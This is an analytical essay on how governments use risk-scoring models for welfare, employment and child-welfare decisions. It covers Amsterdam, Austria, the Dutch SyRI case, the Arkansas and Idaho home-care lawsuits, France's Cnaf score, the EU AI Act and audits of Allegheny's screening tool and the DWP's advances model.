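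*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the city's evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on whether the model worked, and the journalists' version deserves somewhat more weight because they analysed the pilot data themselves. The accounts are easier to reconcile on bias because the pilot was too small to settle the matter. For instance, if the model wrongly flagged 200 people, splitting them by sex and nationality would leave about 50 in each group, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten.

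Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose choices it had found to be biased.

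### What the Participation Council could change

In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of people on welfare. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

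The council thought that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and the model would process everybody's data to find them.

The team met the first objection by removing age from the model and reducing the number of inputs. The other objections were to the project itself, so changing the model could not resolve them. The council sent its letter two months before the team discovered the first version's bias, so it can't have been reacting to those results. Van der Vliet later said that members had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory as well. A model that merely made fewer mistakes than caseworkers would therefore not have satisfied them.

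The argument about proportionality is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because caseworkers already reviewed every application and the model added to an existing intrusion. The model was also meant to find significant errors of any kind, which are presumably more common than fraud. But the 3 percent figure still limits how much good the project could do, and the council could reasonably think the possible gain too small to justify the risk to people who had done nothing wrong.

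De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about how the benefits system worked, and that members were afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, since the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and journalists later found bias in Rotterdam's welfare model. De Koning was probably right that no version would have won the council over, but people who object to a system's purpose would be expected to reject every version of it, and that doesn't make their objection less rational.

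The council's members and other advocates would have started with different problems. They wanted benefits to keep up with the cost of living, and they wanted less paperwork and less distrust from the city. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The team could not have trained such a model on its 3,400 investigations, because people who never apply are never investigated. A consultation that began with the city's existing data and a plan to select applications for investigation was unlikely to produce that idea.

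Goelzer concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role and that the politicians' concerns reflected those of the council. Claimants did influence which facts about them the model used, and the project ended as they had asked. But Groot Wassink stopped it because the city could not rule out discrimination. If the pilot had shown no bias and better accuracy, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's complaint about proportionality would have been just as valid. The consultation gave claimants little say in whether the city should score them at all.

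There is a good argument that the city was right not to give the Participation Council a veto. The council was an unelected advisory body, and a veto would have let it block Smart Check, which many honest applicants might have welcomed if it had really meant fewer investigations. On this view, the decision belonged to elected politicians, but most of them did not make it either. Members of the city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years and just before the pilot began. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote. The claim that an agency's objective is legitimate because citizens elected the government is less convincing when most of their representatives learn of the objective this late.

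Amsterdam could have asked both councils in 2019 whether it should use a model to select people for investigation, and what else it might do with the money. It abolished the Participation Council in 2024. An agency that doesn't intend to reopen its objective should at least tell the people it consults which decisions they can still affect. Formal participatory methods don't give people a say over the objective if the agency applies them only to the choice of inputs.

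### Austria's choice of the middle group

In Austria the dispute was about the objective from the start, because the employment service openly planned to give less help to some of the people with the worst prospects. Its model, AMAS, estimated two probabilities for each jobseeker from the records of similar people, and the service used these probabilities to sort jobseekers into three groups.

| Group | Predicted chance of unsubsidised work | Planned support |
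|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66% for three months' work within seven months | Less spending and quick placement |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the resources, including expensive training |
| Low | Under 25% for six months' work within two years | Counselling by an outside provider and most other measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The service never put people under 25 in the low group, and it kept supporting priority groups such as disabled people and the over-50s regardless of their score. The classification did not affect unemployment benefits. Jobseekers in the low group would keep access to 90–95 percent of support measures, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, so critics who called them abandoned were exaggerating. But some people with little education may need specialised training most.

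The case for this plan was efficiency. The service expected its money to achieve the most for the middle group, because people with high chances will mostly find work by themselves and people with low chances may not find it even after an expensive course. AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen* explains in its scripted answers that outside providers would take over intensive support for the low group, freeing advisers' time for the middle group and for placing people in jobs.

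This resembles ranking people by expected benefit, but AMAS predicted whether people would find work and did not estimate how much a course would change their chances. Marte-Huainigg's slides include a reminder to staff that the model identifies correlations, not causes. Suppose a course would raise one jobseeker's chance of lasting work from 20 to 40 percent and another's from 50 to 60 percent. The first would gain twice as much, but the second is more likely to be in the middle group and get the place. The service may have been right that people in the middle usually gain most, but it could not confirm this from the model's predictions.

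The service also changed how it measured its performance. For 2020 it judged the success of training only by results in the middle group, and while it set up the outside counselling, it suspended a target for the share of low-group jobseekers who received support. A manager would then get no credit for successfully training someone in the low group, but would not be penalised for failing. The share of unemployed people who had long been without steady work had risen from 14 percent in 2009 to about 33 percent in 2019.

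Organisations that represent people with poor prospects objected strongly. In *Heftige Kritik an der Wiedereinführung des AMS-Algorithmus*, ÖZIV, a national disability organisation, warned that the model would considerably worsen disabled people's position in the labour market. Kontrast.at, a partisan news site, argued that people with health problems or little schooling should get more help to make up for these disadvantages, but that the model would give them less because of them. It also estimated that the model would put about 50,000 people in the wrong group. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) connected the system to austerity in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria: How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*.

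The service told its advisers to reply that the labour market discriminates and that the model only reflects this. That is a fair defence of the prediction, because a model that ignored employers' reluctance to hire older or disabled people would be worse at identifying who needs help. But the service itself decided to spend less on people because employers are reluctant to hire them. The same kind of prediction can also support a different policy. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), the employment service in Flanders, Belgium, has used similar scores to help staff decide whom to contact first, starting with the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment.

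### Five years in the Austrian courts

The courts, however, mostly considered whether the model or the adviser made the decision. AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service could show a suitable legal basis. European data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The service said its advisers always made the final decision, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban.

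Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It relied on a European Court of Justice judgment, issued two weeks earlier, about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Under that judgment, producing a score can itself be a prohibited automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily, even when a person formally decides. The Austrian court therefore held that leaving the final decision to an adviser was not enough to rule out a prohibited automated decision, and that the lower court had to determine how much the score influenced decisions in practice.

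The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, were trained in what the model left out, and could correct the result, and had to if they disagreed with it. The service also monitored whether advisers were accepting scores too routinely. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court ruled out an ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one.

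The service's court victory came too late to matter much, because it had deleted everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). The model never went into regular use, so the court was judging safeguards that had operated only in a pilot. Advisers with heavier caseloads might have followed the score more closely. The ruling also did not decide whether it was right to favour the middle group. A jobseeker with poor prospects could have had a conscientious adviser and a lawful classification but still lacked access to the training they wanted.

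### Can a public opinion poll replace consultation?

An agency that finds consultation slow or unrepresentative might prefer a survey, but experiments by Dong and colleagues show what a survey could miss. In the first, 987 Americans, about a fifth of them welfare claimants, considered 36 versions of an AI system for deciding welfare claims. Public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more people. For each version, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, a one-week gain in speed made up for 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy.

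Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than other people's on average. A second experiment with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, found a gap of 5.7 points. These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and they don't show that claimants reject AI altogether. But a poll of the general public would largely hide them. If claimants made up a fifth of the sample, the overall average would be 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'.

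The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the groups, in effect assuming that claimants felt much as they did. In Britain, participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points and so recognised only about a quarter of the gap. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. The study found no clear evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits.

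The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a human official, but this had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a summary of the research from one of the institutions behind it, calls for agencies to involve vulnerable groups directly in developing such systems.

A public poll is a poor guide to what claimants want, though a government has good reason to use one to find out whether voters will tolerate a system. Officials who try to imagine a claimant's view may make the same mistake as the non-claimants in the experiments. Surveying claimants separately would be better and fairly cheap, and it could reach many more people than a 15-member council, whose members may hold stronger views than most claimants.

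A survey of claimants can only measure their answers to the questions it includes. In a third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as other people did but gave speed only about half as much. This is surprising, since claimants are the ones who have to wait. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about things that non-claimants don't recognise, but the experiment could not identify them because the systems differed only in speed and accuracy. Amsterdam's Participation Council could write its own letter, and it objected to the use of claimants' data and to the lack of democratic control.

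## Appeals and lawsuits by the people who are ranked

People whom an agency never consulted, or consulted and then ignored, can still appeal or sue. How far this gets them depends on what they are complaining about. Suppose an agency sets a person's weekly hours of home care with an invented formula:

hours = 8 + 4 × (number of daily tasks the person cannot do alone)

Suppose the rule gives a person 8 hours of care plus 4 for each task she can't do, so a woman who can't do five tasks should get 28. If the assessor recorded only four tasks, she gets 24 hours, and her complaint is that her data are wrong. If the assessor recorded all five but the software multiplied by 3 instead of 4, she gets 23, and her complaint is that the agency applied the rule wrongly. If the agency lowers the multiplier in the rule itself to 2 because it wants to save money, she gets 18. Her data and the arithmetic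 are then both right, so her complaint is that the formula serves the wrong objective.

An ordinary appeal can correct wrong data or a misapplied rule, because a reviewer can check the file against the facts and repeat the calculation. But a reviewer who has to use the same formula can do little about its objective, and this seems to be the case in Australia's internal reviews of home-care levels. To challenge the formula itself, a claimant usually has to go to court and show that it breaks a law.

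People who don't know they were scored can't make any of these complaints. The sicker patients whom the hospital's cost model ranked too low for extra care presumably never heard from the programme, so they had no refusal to appeal.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

The Dutch government likewise kept most people ignorant about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which it used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax office agreed on a joint project and supplied their files, which could cover 17 categories of personal data. A risk model gave people points for certain indicators, with more points for rarer ones. Analysts checked everyone who scored above a cutoff and sent the other bodies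 a "risk report" on those who seemed worth investigating.

The bodies could use a report for up to 20 months, and the ministry could keep it for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person it was about. People could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but they would have had little reason to ask unless they already suspected they were in it.

Several civil-rights groups and two writers sued the state, arguing that SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court refused to hear the two writers' claims because they had shown no concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. They probably could not have shown this, given how little the state disclosed. The case went ahead only because the court allowed some of the organisations to sue on behalf of wider interests.

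In February 2020 the court ruled against the state but did not object to its goal, accepting that fraud cost hundreds of millions of euros and that there was a pressing need to combat it. The claimants had challenged the state's whole approach, arguing that it should instead demand better proof when people first applied for benefits. The court rejected this argument for lack of evidence that better checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary. It also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

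The state lost because the law contained too few safeguards. Nobody outside the government could check the indicators or how the model combined them, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make connections based on bias about poverty or an immigrant background. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law.

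The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, so the judgment is final. It ended SyRI but left in force the separate provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud, and the court said that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. A government could therefore pursue the same objective with a more transparent tool. Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019 but kept its own welfare fraud model until about 2021.

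### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho were in a better position to sue because they were already receiving care and could see it shrink. ARChoices, part of Arkansas's Medicaid programme, pays for attendants who help people at home. Nurses decided how many hours each person received until 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups instead. The change affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). The people who sued said their hours had fallen by 43 percent on average (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia).

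The first challenge, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, went to trial in federal court in October 2016. Ethel Jacobs argued that the department lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours, meaning standards that a person can find out and check, and that it had not given her proper notice. The judge ruled for the department on the standards, but Jacobs won a permanent injunction on the notice claim.

Seven other ARChoices clients sued in state court in January 2017, challenging how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the algorithm. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, the court quickly barred the department from reassessing the seven and reducing their hours. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's public notice had not properly explained the new method, and he banned the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule correctly.

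The department could not go back to having nurses allocate hours, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told it that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate them, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* reported. Federal officials had approved an algorithm for the programme and would not accept professional judgement in its place. In this respect, the state had to pursue consistency, a goal that somebody else had set.

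The department then issued an emergency rule. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp disagreed with the majority and wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the earlier order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. While a further appeal was pending, the department issued another rule and the lower court lifted its injunction, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

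The lawsuits protected the seven clients' hours of care while the courts considered their case, and for someone who needs help getting out of bed, that may matter more than the final ruling. But the two rulings that clients won were about notice, so the department could comply by explaining its method better and did not have to choose one that gave people enough care.

### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget each year, and their care plan can't cost more than this unless they appeal. The state calculates the budget with a formula. In July 2011 it changed the formula's variables, their weights and the constant, and many people's budgets fell, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Courthouse News reports that one benchmark budget dropped from $54,965 to $24,476.

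The notices stated the new amount but did not explain the reduction. The people affected said the state refused to disclose the formula. Somebody who knows only the new total can't tell whether an assessor made a mistake, the department miscalculated, or the state decided to spend less, so they don't know what to appeal.

The clients, represented by the ACLU of Idaho, brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and won an injunction that restored more than $16 million of assistance. The state revised its notices, but Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the revised notices still gave people "nothing more than the general explanation" that several factors might have affected their budgets, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

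In March 2016 Winmill went further and held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, and ordered it to add substantial safeguards. The decision draws on the idea in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a benefit people qualify for is a form of property. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) also notes that moving disabled people from institutions into homes can both save money and improve care, so the interests of the state and its clients overlapped a good deal.

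A settlement in Idaho gave clients clearer notices and the right to copy their assessment records, including the assessor's scoring book. These changes make it easier to find wrong data or a miscalculation. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* also describes a new written "health and safety" standard that would define what a person has to show to get a higher budget.

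Of all the changes in these cases, this standard came closest to changing an objective. A client could now argue that a correctly calculated budget was too small to keep them healthy and safe. But clients had to ask for an exception, so the standard did not necessarily help those who accepted the formula's result. It was also slow to take effect. The lawsuit began in 2012, and the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

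### European rights over automated decisions

European claimants can also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions and was at issue in the Austrian case. Consent, a contract or a law with suitable safeguards can still permit such a decision.

Under the 2023 SCHUFA ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a score can itself count as a decision, so an agency can't easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. But Article 22 mainly concerns how an agency decides, and an employee who reviews each case carefully can still pursue the objective that claimants dislike, as the Austrian case showed.

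In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

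In the home-care example, an agency could tell the woman that each further task she couldn't do would add two hours. She could then check whether the agency had counted her tasks correctly. Knowing that the multiplier was 2 might also help her campaign for a more generous formula, but it would not entitle her to one. The right to such an explanation is most secure when the score counts as an automated decision under Article 22, and EU law lets national governments restrict that right for reasons that include social security.

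### The French family benefits score

A central question in a case against France's national family benefits fund, the Cnaf, is whether a score counts as a decision. Every month, the Cnaf calculates a risk score for each of the 13.8 million households that receive benefits from local offices. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the latest version of the model, introduced in January 2026. It is a logistic regression that estimates which households are likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. It has two formulas, one with 17 inputs and one with 11, because France recently began to pre-fill some income declarations.

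*Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and its fellow claimants, lists the weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk. In one formula, households that receive more than €1,400 a month in benefits have an odds ratio of 2.9, which would raise a 5 percent risk to about 13 percent. An income of about twice the minimum wage has a ratio of 0.4 in the same formula, which would lower a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent.

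In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the Cnaf's refusal to abolish the score. They say the score breaches Article 22, is disproportionate and discriminates against poorer people and other groups. Ten more organisations have since joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

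On Article 22, the Cnaf argues that a score is not a decision, because its inspectors choose whom to check and can take account of other information and of practical matters such as the route for their home visits. The claimants reply that the inspectors work from lists ordered by score. They quote minutes of the Cnaf's ethics committee from November 2025 (Cnaf, 2025), which record that inspectors check nearly every household in the top 1 percent. The same minutes record a warning of a real risk that the score will count as an automated decision if it is decisive, even with a person involved. The claimants seem to have the better argument for households at the top of the list, but their argument is weaker for those further down, where inspectors have more choice.

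The discrimination claim bears more directly on the Cnaf's objective. A Cnaf study from October 2025 compared the highest-scoring 5 percent of households with the rest. According to the claimants, it found that lone parents, unemployed people and couples with at least one foreign partner were overrepresented among the high scorers, in both the old model and the new one. The Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. It also says that its targeting will by construction affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it targets households with no income less. The claimants reply that they object to this construction itself.

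The Cnaf has a point, because benefits that depend on income and family circumstances are easy to get wrong, so an accurate search for large overpayments would probably select many poor households. But the claimants are disputing how the agency uses the prediction, not whether it is accurate. Indirect discrimination is lawful only if the agency can show that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The Cnaf may therefore have to explain why it trains the model only on overpayments when it says its checks are also meant to find money it owes claimants. A search for both overpayments and underpayments might send inspectors to many of the same households, but more of those households would gain from the visit.

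The Conseil d'État told the claimants that it would stop accepting written arguments at the end of January 2026, and they expected a hearing that spring. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The claimants want it to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral could delay the decision further, but the Court of Justice's answer would apply across the EU.

The Cnaf has meanwhile published the code of its new model, on 15 January 2026, after previously refusing to disclose the code in use. It says the new model leaves out nationality, sex, address and the results of earlier checks. It attributes these changes to its new ethics policy, though the lawsuit may well have added pressure. The model's objective is still to find overpayments.

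### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Five days after publishing its new code, the Cnaf was still defending secrecy in the Conseil d'État, according to La Quadrature du Net. Agencies have a serious argument for secrecy. The Dutch government told the Hague court that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew SyRI's indicators. For instance, if a model flags people who rent several garages in one neighbourhood, a fraudster who knows this can rent them under another name.

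The usual reply is that people can't change many of the inputs at will. Parents can't change the age of a 20-year-old child, and hardly anyone would give up €1,400 a month in benefits to lower a risk score. A claimant could lie about their income, but the Cnaf now receives much of this information from other sources. For inputs like these, publication lets honest people check their scores without giving dishonest people much help.

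People can correct the income that the Cnaf has pre-filled for them. If they lower it by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations, they become 2.9 times as likely to be among the households the model targets, according to ethics committee minutes from Cnaf (2025). A cheat who knows this could make smaller corrections, and an honest person might lose benefits by leaving a real mistake uncorrected. According to the minutes, such corrections are rare and usually wrong, so using them in the model probably does help the Cnaf find errors.

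An agency could reasonably keep a few inputs of this kind secret while publishing the target, the other inputs and the number of people it flags. The Hague court allowed for this possibility when it said that further legal safeguards might compensate for people's inability to see how the model works. For example, an independent body could inspect the secret parts. The Cnaf's decision to publish everything should also give some evidence of how much harm disclosure does. If many people learn to avoid a high score, inspectors should start finding fewer overpayments among the households flagged by the model.

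### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It is debatable whether this covers a model that only chooses which claims to check, and whether a simple logistic regression counts as AI. Where the Act applies, the agency must tell people that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. This would help with the problem the two writers had in the SyRI case. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, even if an official made it.

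Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe what they will use the system for, whom it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, how staff will supervise it, and how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator. The assessment could reveal a disputed objective before anyone loses money. But the agency writes it, and the Act does not require the agency to show that its objective is better than the alternatives or to get the consent of the people it ranks.

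These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems, and EU lawmakers took up the postponement in 2026. The proposal did not expressly delay the individual right to an explanation, which is in a separate part of the Act, but that right depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. If the Act covers the Cnaf's current model, the fund could use it for several more years before these duties apply.

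## What audits can show about a model's objective

An outsider can learn a lot about a model's objective by auditing it, if the agency supplies the right information. The auditor needs to know which outcome the model predicts, because a model can accurately predict the wrong one. The auditor also needs the cutoff and any exceptions to it, since the same scores can lead to a few checks or to thousands. Results for people the model did not flag show what it missed, and data on age, race, disability and similar traits show which groups its mistakes affect.

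Agencies seldom supply all of this. The DWP's public record of its Universal Credit advances model describes the target only as "historic Advances outcome data". The department withheld from the record how often it uses the model and how complete the training data are. Trendall counted 17 fields from which the department had removed details.

### Learning about people the model did not flag

An agency learns the truth mainly about the cases it acts on, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and staff find errors in 100 of them. The agency knows that one flag in ten was right, but not how many errors are in the other 9,000 claims. If it checks 500 of those at random and finds 10 errors, it can estimate that the 9,000 contain about 180, which would mean the model found 100 of roughly 280 errors. With a sample this small, the number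 of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 330.

The DWP does this on a large scale through its yearly random checks for overpayments and underpayments. According to the NAO, the benefits these checks covered in 2025-26 made up 91 percent of the department's benefit spending.

The advances model has a random sample too, but the published description of it is puzzling. In its fairness analysis, the DWP says it combines a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. It then compares the fraud rate among high-risk requests with the rate in this mixture, and concludes that the model is 2.9 times as effective.

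That figure can't come from a simple half-and-half mixture. If h is the fraud rate among high-risk requests and l the rate among low-risk ones, the mixture's rate is (h + l) / 2, and the ratio is

h ÷ [(h + l) / 2] = 2h / (h + l)

This ratio can never exceed 2, even if the low-risk requests contain no fraud. The department presumably weighted the sample to match the actual proportions of high-risk and low-risk requests, although the description leaves this out. If so, the share of fraudulent requests that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of all requests that it flags. A model that flags 5 percent of requests would catch about 14.5 percent of the fraudulent ones. The department withholds the share it flags, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure.

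Random checks send investigators to people whom nobody suspects. Delaying a few hundred advances by a day may be justified if it shows what a model misses. Random visits to families whose cases a hotline would otherwise dismiss are much harder to justify. Such visits also wouldn't correct a bad prediction target. In Allegheny County, they would only show how often courts remove children from homes that screeners would not have investigated.

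### The audit of Allegheny's screening tool

Allegheny County gave outside auditors much more than the DWP has published. For *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) obtained anonymised records of child-welfare referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. They also received the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of data from its use in early 2021. They mostly analysed the version in use in July 2021. The county had since replaced it, but they believed that several of the same design choices still shaped its successor.

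The auditors varied those choices to see what changed. One choice was the county's practice of judging a household by its highest-scoring child. A referral counts as "high risk" and gets an investigation by default if any child scores 18 or more out of 20 and at least one child is under 16. In the audit's example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but a 15-year-old in the same household scores 18, so the whole family counts as high risk.

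Taking the highest score among a family's children almost automatically gives large families higher results. Each score from 1 to 20 covers about 5 percent of children in the test data, so roughly 15 percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one such child. Siblings share much of their family's history, so the real effect is smaller.

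When the auditors compared individual children's scores, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. But under the household policy, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. (Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black.) Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

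The county has a reasonable argument for using the highest score. Its policy was to assess every child on a referral even before it had the tool, and an agency afraid of missing a child in danger would want to know which child is at greatest risk. But the developers had mostly reported how well the tool performed for individual children. When the auditors measured its performance by household, as the county used it, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial gaps. County officials who read only the developers' figures would have thought the tool performed better than it did.

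The auditors also retrained the model without certain records. They used the developers' own measure, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Records that add to a family's score | Black households affected | Non-Black households affected | Accuracy with all records | Accuracy without these records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% | 0.739 | 0.737 (all juvenile probation data removed) |
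| Anyone ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% | 0.739 | 0.737 (all "ever-in" records removed) |
| Anyone ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% | 0.739 | 0.737 (all "ever-in" records removed) |

A family can't remove its "ever-in" records. If a parent once spent a night in the county jail, even without a conviction, that record is part of every later referral. The auditors found that these records added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, so including them was a policy choice that the county can't defend as a technical necessity.

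The tool affected people with disabilities through records of mental health and addiction services. The version the auditors studied used three features based on these records, including whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with those services. When the auditors compared people in the data who matched on every other feature, those with a history scored up to three points higher, enough to move a child from 15 to 18. The county's databases cover public services, so a parent who pays for private therapy probably leaves no such record. According to HRDAG, the US Department of Justice also became concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

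The retraining results are good evidence that the county could have left out the "ever-in" records and still predicted removals about as well, but weaker evidence about how much families would have gained. Among referrals with five or more people, the gap between Black and non-Black households in recommended investigations was 17.4 percentage points, and removing the records reduced it only to 15.6. Other inputs evidently carry much of the same information. The accuracy measure also averages over the whole ranking, so a tiny change in it could hide a larger change near a score of 18, where the county's rule takes effect.

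The auditors asked the county for comment twice, in January and February 2023, and had received none when they published. In its reply to the 2017 ethical review, the county had called the tool "more accurate" and "inherently more transparent" than its existing ways of making decisions. The auditors compared versions of the tool with one another, not with screeners working alone, so the audit doesn't refute the claim about accuracy.

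The ACLU researchers explicitly declined to judge whether the tool was "fair". They thought it unclear what should count as an error, because the tool influences the removals it predicts. They still used the county's measures to show that the county's choices mattered even by its own standards. This makes the audit harder for the county to dismiss, but it also means that nearly all the audit's figures describe how well the tool predicts removals, not how well it predicts harm.

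### The DWP's own fairness analysis

The DWP's fairness analysis covers advance requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group, the department measured how often the model referred requests to staff and how often staff then refused those requests. It counted a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the request. It published these rates only as ratios to a comparison group's rates, so a ratio of 2 means twice as often.

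Multiplying the two ratios gives the group's relative chance of having a request both referred and refused. Estimating needless checks takes one more assumption. If R is the ratio for referrals, D the ratio for correct referrals and p the share of the comparison group's referrals that are correct, then the group's relative rate of needless checks is

R × (1 − D × p) / (1 − p)

The department doesn't publish p. The last column below assumes that it is 20 percent in every comparison group.

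| Group | Compared with | Referred | Correct when referred | Referred and refused | Needless checks, if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 | 3.09 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
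| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Claimants over 65 had a referral ratio of 49, but very few people of that age can claim Universal Credit, and they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

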